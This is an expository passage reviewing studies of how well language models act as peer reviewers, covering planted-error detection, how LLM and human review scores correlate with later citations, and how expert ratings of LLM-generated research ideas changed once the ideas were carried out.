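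None of the twelve review systems, which included GPT-4.1 and two models trained on peer reviews, reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits. Their scores didn't fall significantly, and their reviews didn't become more negative or contain more about soundness. Averaged over these three measures, the largest difference between flawed and harmless edits was 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was 1.70 for a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, so the test could detect such a reaction.

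People might not have reacted strongly either, since each version had only one planted flaw, but the study had no human reviewers for comparison. Three researchers checked a sample of the edits and thought about 90% of them damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones.

Other early results are mixed. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) also found that substantive flaws lowered scores only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. In *AI-Driven Review Systems* (Tyser, Segev and colleagues, 2024), LLM scores fell after the researchers inserted errors, and they fell most for exaggerated claims. A reader can often spot an exaggerated claim from its wording, but has to compare distant parts of the paper to find a broken link between a result and a conclusion.

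### Newer models find more

The models in these studies are old or well behind the best. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, in which they had planted 357 errors. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected the mathematics, the numbers, the descriptions of cited work and the general consistency of the text. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions.

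| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

These rates are far above Alharbi's, but the errors were also different. The first errors that *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted in ten psychology papers were so basic that the models caught them all, and the benchmark needed subtler ones. Detection rates depend on the errors as well as the model, so only rates on the same errors are comparable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were tested on the same errors with the same short prompt, so the gap of about 50 points between them is a real difference between models.

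A reviewer could find every error by objecting to every sentence, so Zubeldia and colleagues also counted false alarms on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers.

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. Training a model to write like human reviewers evidently doesn't make it good at finding errors, which bears on the use of human reviews as a standard. The model's small size is probably part of the reason, so the result doesn't show that the training did harm.

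Zubeldia and colleagues measured only whether models detect errors. A model that finds 81% of planted errors could lower its scores accordingly, or it could list the errors and leave the score unchanged. Repeating Dycke and Gurevych's comparison of flawed and harmless versions with current models would show which happens.

### Later citations

Huang and Zhou compared human and LLM scores with the number of citations that ICLR 2025 papers had received after 17 months. Of their 232 papers, 126 had the necessary records and at least one citation. The mean human score had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations. The best of the five LLM methods, in which GPT-4o-mini scores five papers in one prompt, reached 0.380.

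An LLM method could predict citations only because its scores resemble the reviewers' scores, in which case it adds nothing to them. Huang and Zhou checked this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely a method's scores would track citations among papers with the same human score:

partial correlation = (r(M,C) − r(M,H) × r(H,C)) / √((1 − r(M,H)²) × (1 − r(H,C)²))

Here M is the method's score, C is the citation count and H is the mean human score. For scoring in groups of five, the numerator is 0.380 − 0.242 × 0.568 = 0.243 and the denominator is 0.799, so the result is 0.304.

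| Method (GPT-4o-mini, abstracts only) | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with citations | After the control for human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring five papers together | 0.242 | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Elo | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Direct rating | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.090 |

Only group scoring's correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the three methods in the table, it agreed least with the reviewers, so a researcher choosing on that basis would have discarded it. Among accepted papers, it was also the only LLM method that clearly predicted citations, with a correlation of 0.330, compared with 0.430 for human scores. The other four LLM methods had correlations between −0.08 and 0.10 among these papers, so they mainly separated papers likely to be accepted from papers likely to be rejected.

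The partial correlation of 0.304 could be too high because the human scores are noisy, so controlling for them removes only part of what the reviewers know. Correcting for this lowers it to between 0.25 and 0.29, depending on the reliability assumed, so noise explains little of it. Chance is a bigger concern, because with 126 papers the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.46. Huang and Zhou present the result as something to test further. The correlation might also have little to do with quality, because a model comparing five abstracts may favor the one on the most fashionable topic, and fashionable topics attract citations.

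The large human lead may not hold generally either. Huang and Zhou chose their papers to cover the range of human scores evenly, which makes human scores better predictors than they would be on ordinary submissions. They cite Tran and colleagues, who found that review scores at ICLR 2020 correlated with citation rates at only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers.

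In two other studies, LLMs' scores correlated more strongly with papers' later impact than human scores did. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), the correlation with a longer-term citation measure was 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b's. A model can do well on such a test by recognising papers that were already famous when it was trained. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports correlations of 0.18 for human ratings and 0.427 for a model designed to align reviews with long-term impact, among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data. Leaving out less-cited papers narrows the range of outcomes and probably lowers both figures.

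Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on the size of a field, the authors' reputations and how useful a paper is as a tool or benchmark. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, or in passing. *APRES* (2026) counts only "influential" citations to filter out passing mentions, but its 26,707 conference papers averaged just 2.07 each, so small chance differences can change a paper's rank.

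Reviewers' scores also influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. A high score can lead to acceptance or a conference talk, which brings readers and then citations. An LLM's score in an experiment has no such effect. Human scores were also correlated with citations among rejected papers (0.408), so publicity from acceptance can't explain the whole correlation. But that publicity still gives reviewers an advantage in the comparison.

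### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct test of a research idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with ideas from the 2024 experiment, in which experts had rated an LLM's ideas above those of researchers. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. People had written 19 of the ideas and the LLM had written 24. The researchers could adjust the experimental details but not the core method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code on similar scales.

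| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the LLM's ideas were significantly ahead on all four scores. Afterwards they were behind on all four, although with 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The LLM's ideas fell further on every score, and each of these differences in the fall was statistically significant.

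The experts' first scores also did not predict which ideas would do well. The rank correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the LLM's ideas and 0.12 for the human ones. Across all four scores, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.18.

Such small groups leave a margin of error of at least 0.4 on each correlation, so a moderate link remains possible. The first scores were also very noisy. If two reviewers' scores for the same idea correlate at only about 0.12, as the 2024 split-half result suggests, the mean of two or three reviews could correlate at no more than about 0.5 with any outcome, even one measured perfectly. Some of the failure to predict may therefore come from having too few reviews per idea. But random noise can't explain why scores for the LLM's ideas fell so much further as a group. The first reviewers must have shared a tendency to overrate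 those ideas, which more reviews of the same kind would not have removed.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Several first-round reviewers had made their praise conditional on the experiments working, while nearly all the second-round reviewers considered the actual results. One LLM idea got high marks for excitement partly because it included a planned evaluation by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Six LLM ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the main result.

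The second scores are also expert opinions, and they depend on how well someone carried out the idea. But the reviewers rated both groups of papers as about equally faithful to the original ideas, and they could see whether the method had worked. All the ideas were about prompting language models, so the first scores might be more reliable in fields where experts can better predict from experience what will work.

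This makes experts' first scores a weaker reference for checking how well an LLM judges research ideas. A judge that reproduced those scores exactly would have put the LLM's ideas 0.79 points ahead overall, but they finished 0.56 points behind. The LLM judges that disagreed with experts about ideas in 2024 may still have been right about which ideas would succeed. Agreement with first scores shows that a judge can predict experts' first impressions, which is useful to someone who has to persuade a funding panel but less useful to someone choosing which experiment to run.

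When software can run the experiment, researchers can sometimes do without an LLM judge. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements AI-generated ideas for training language models, runs them and measures whether performance improves. Within ten rounds of search, the system found training methods that substantially outperformed standard baselines. When the researchers instead trained the idea-writing model on the measured results, it settled on safe, simple ideas, which raised the average result but not the best one.
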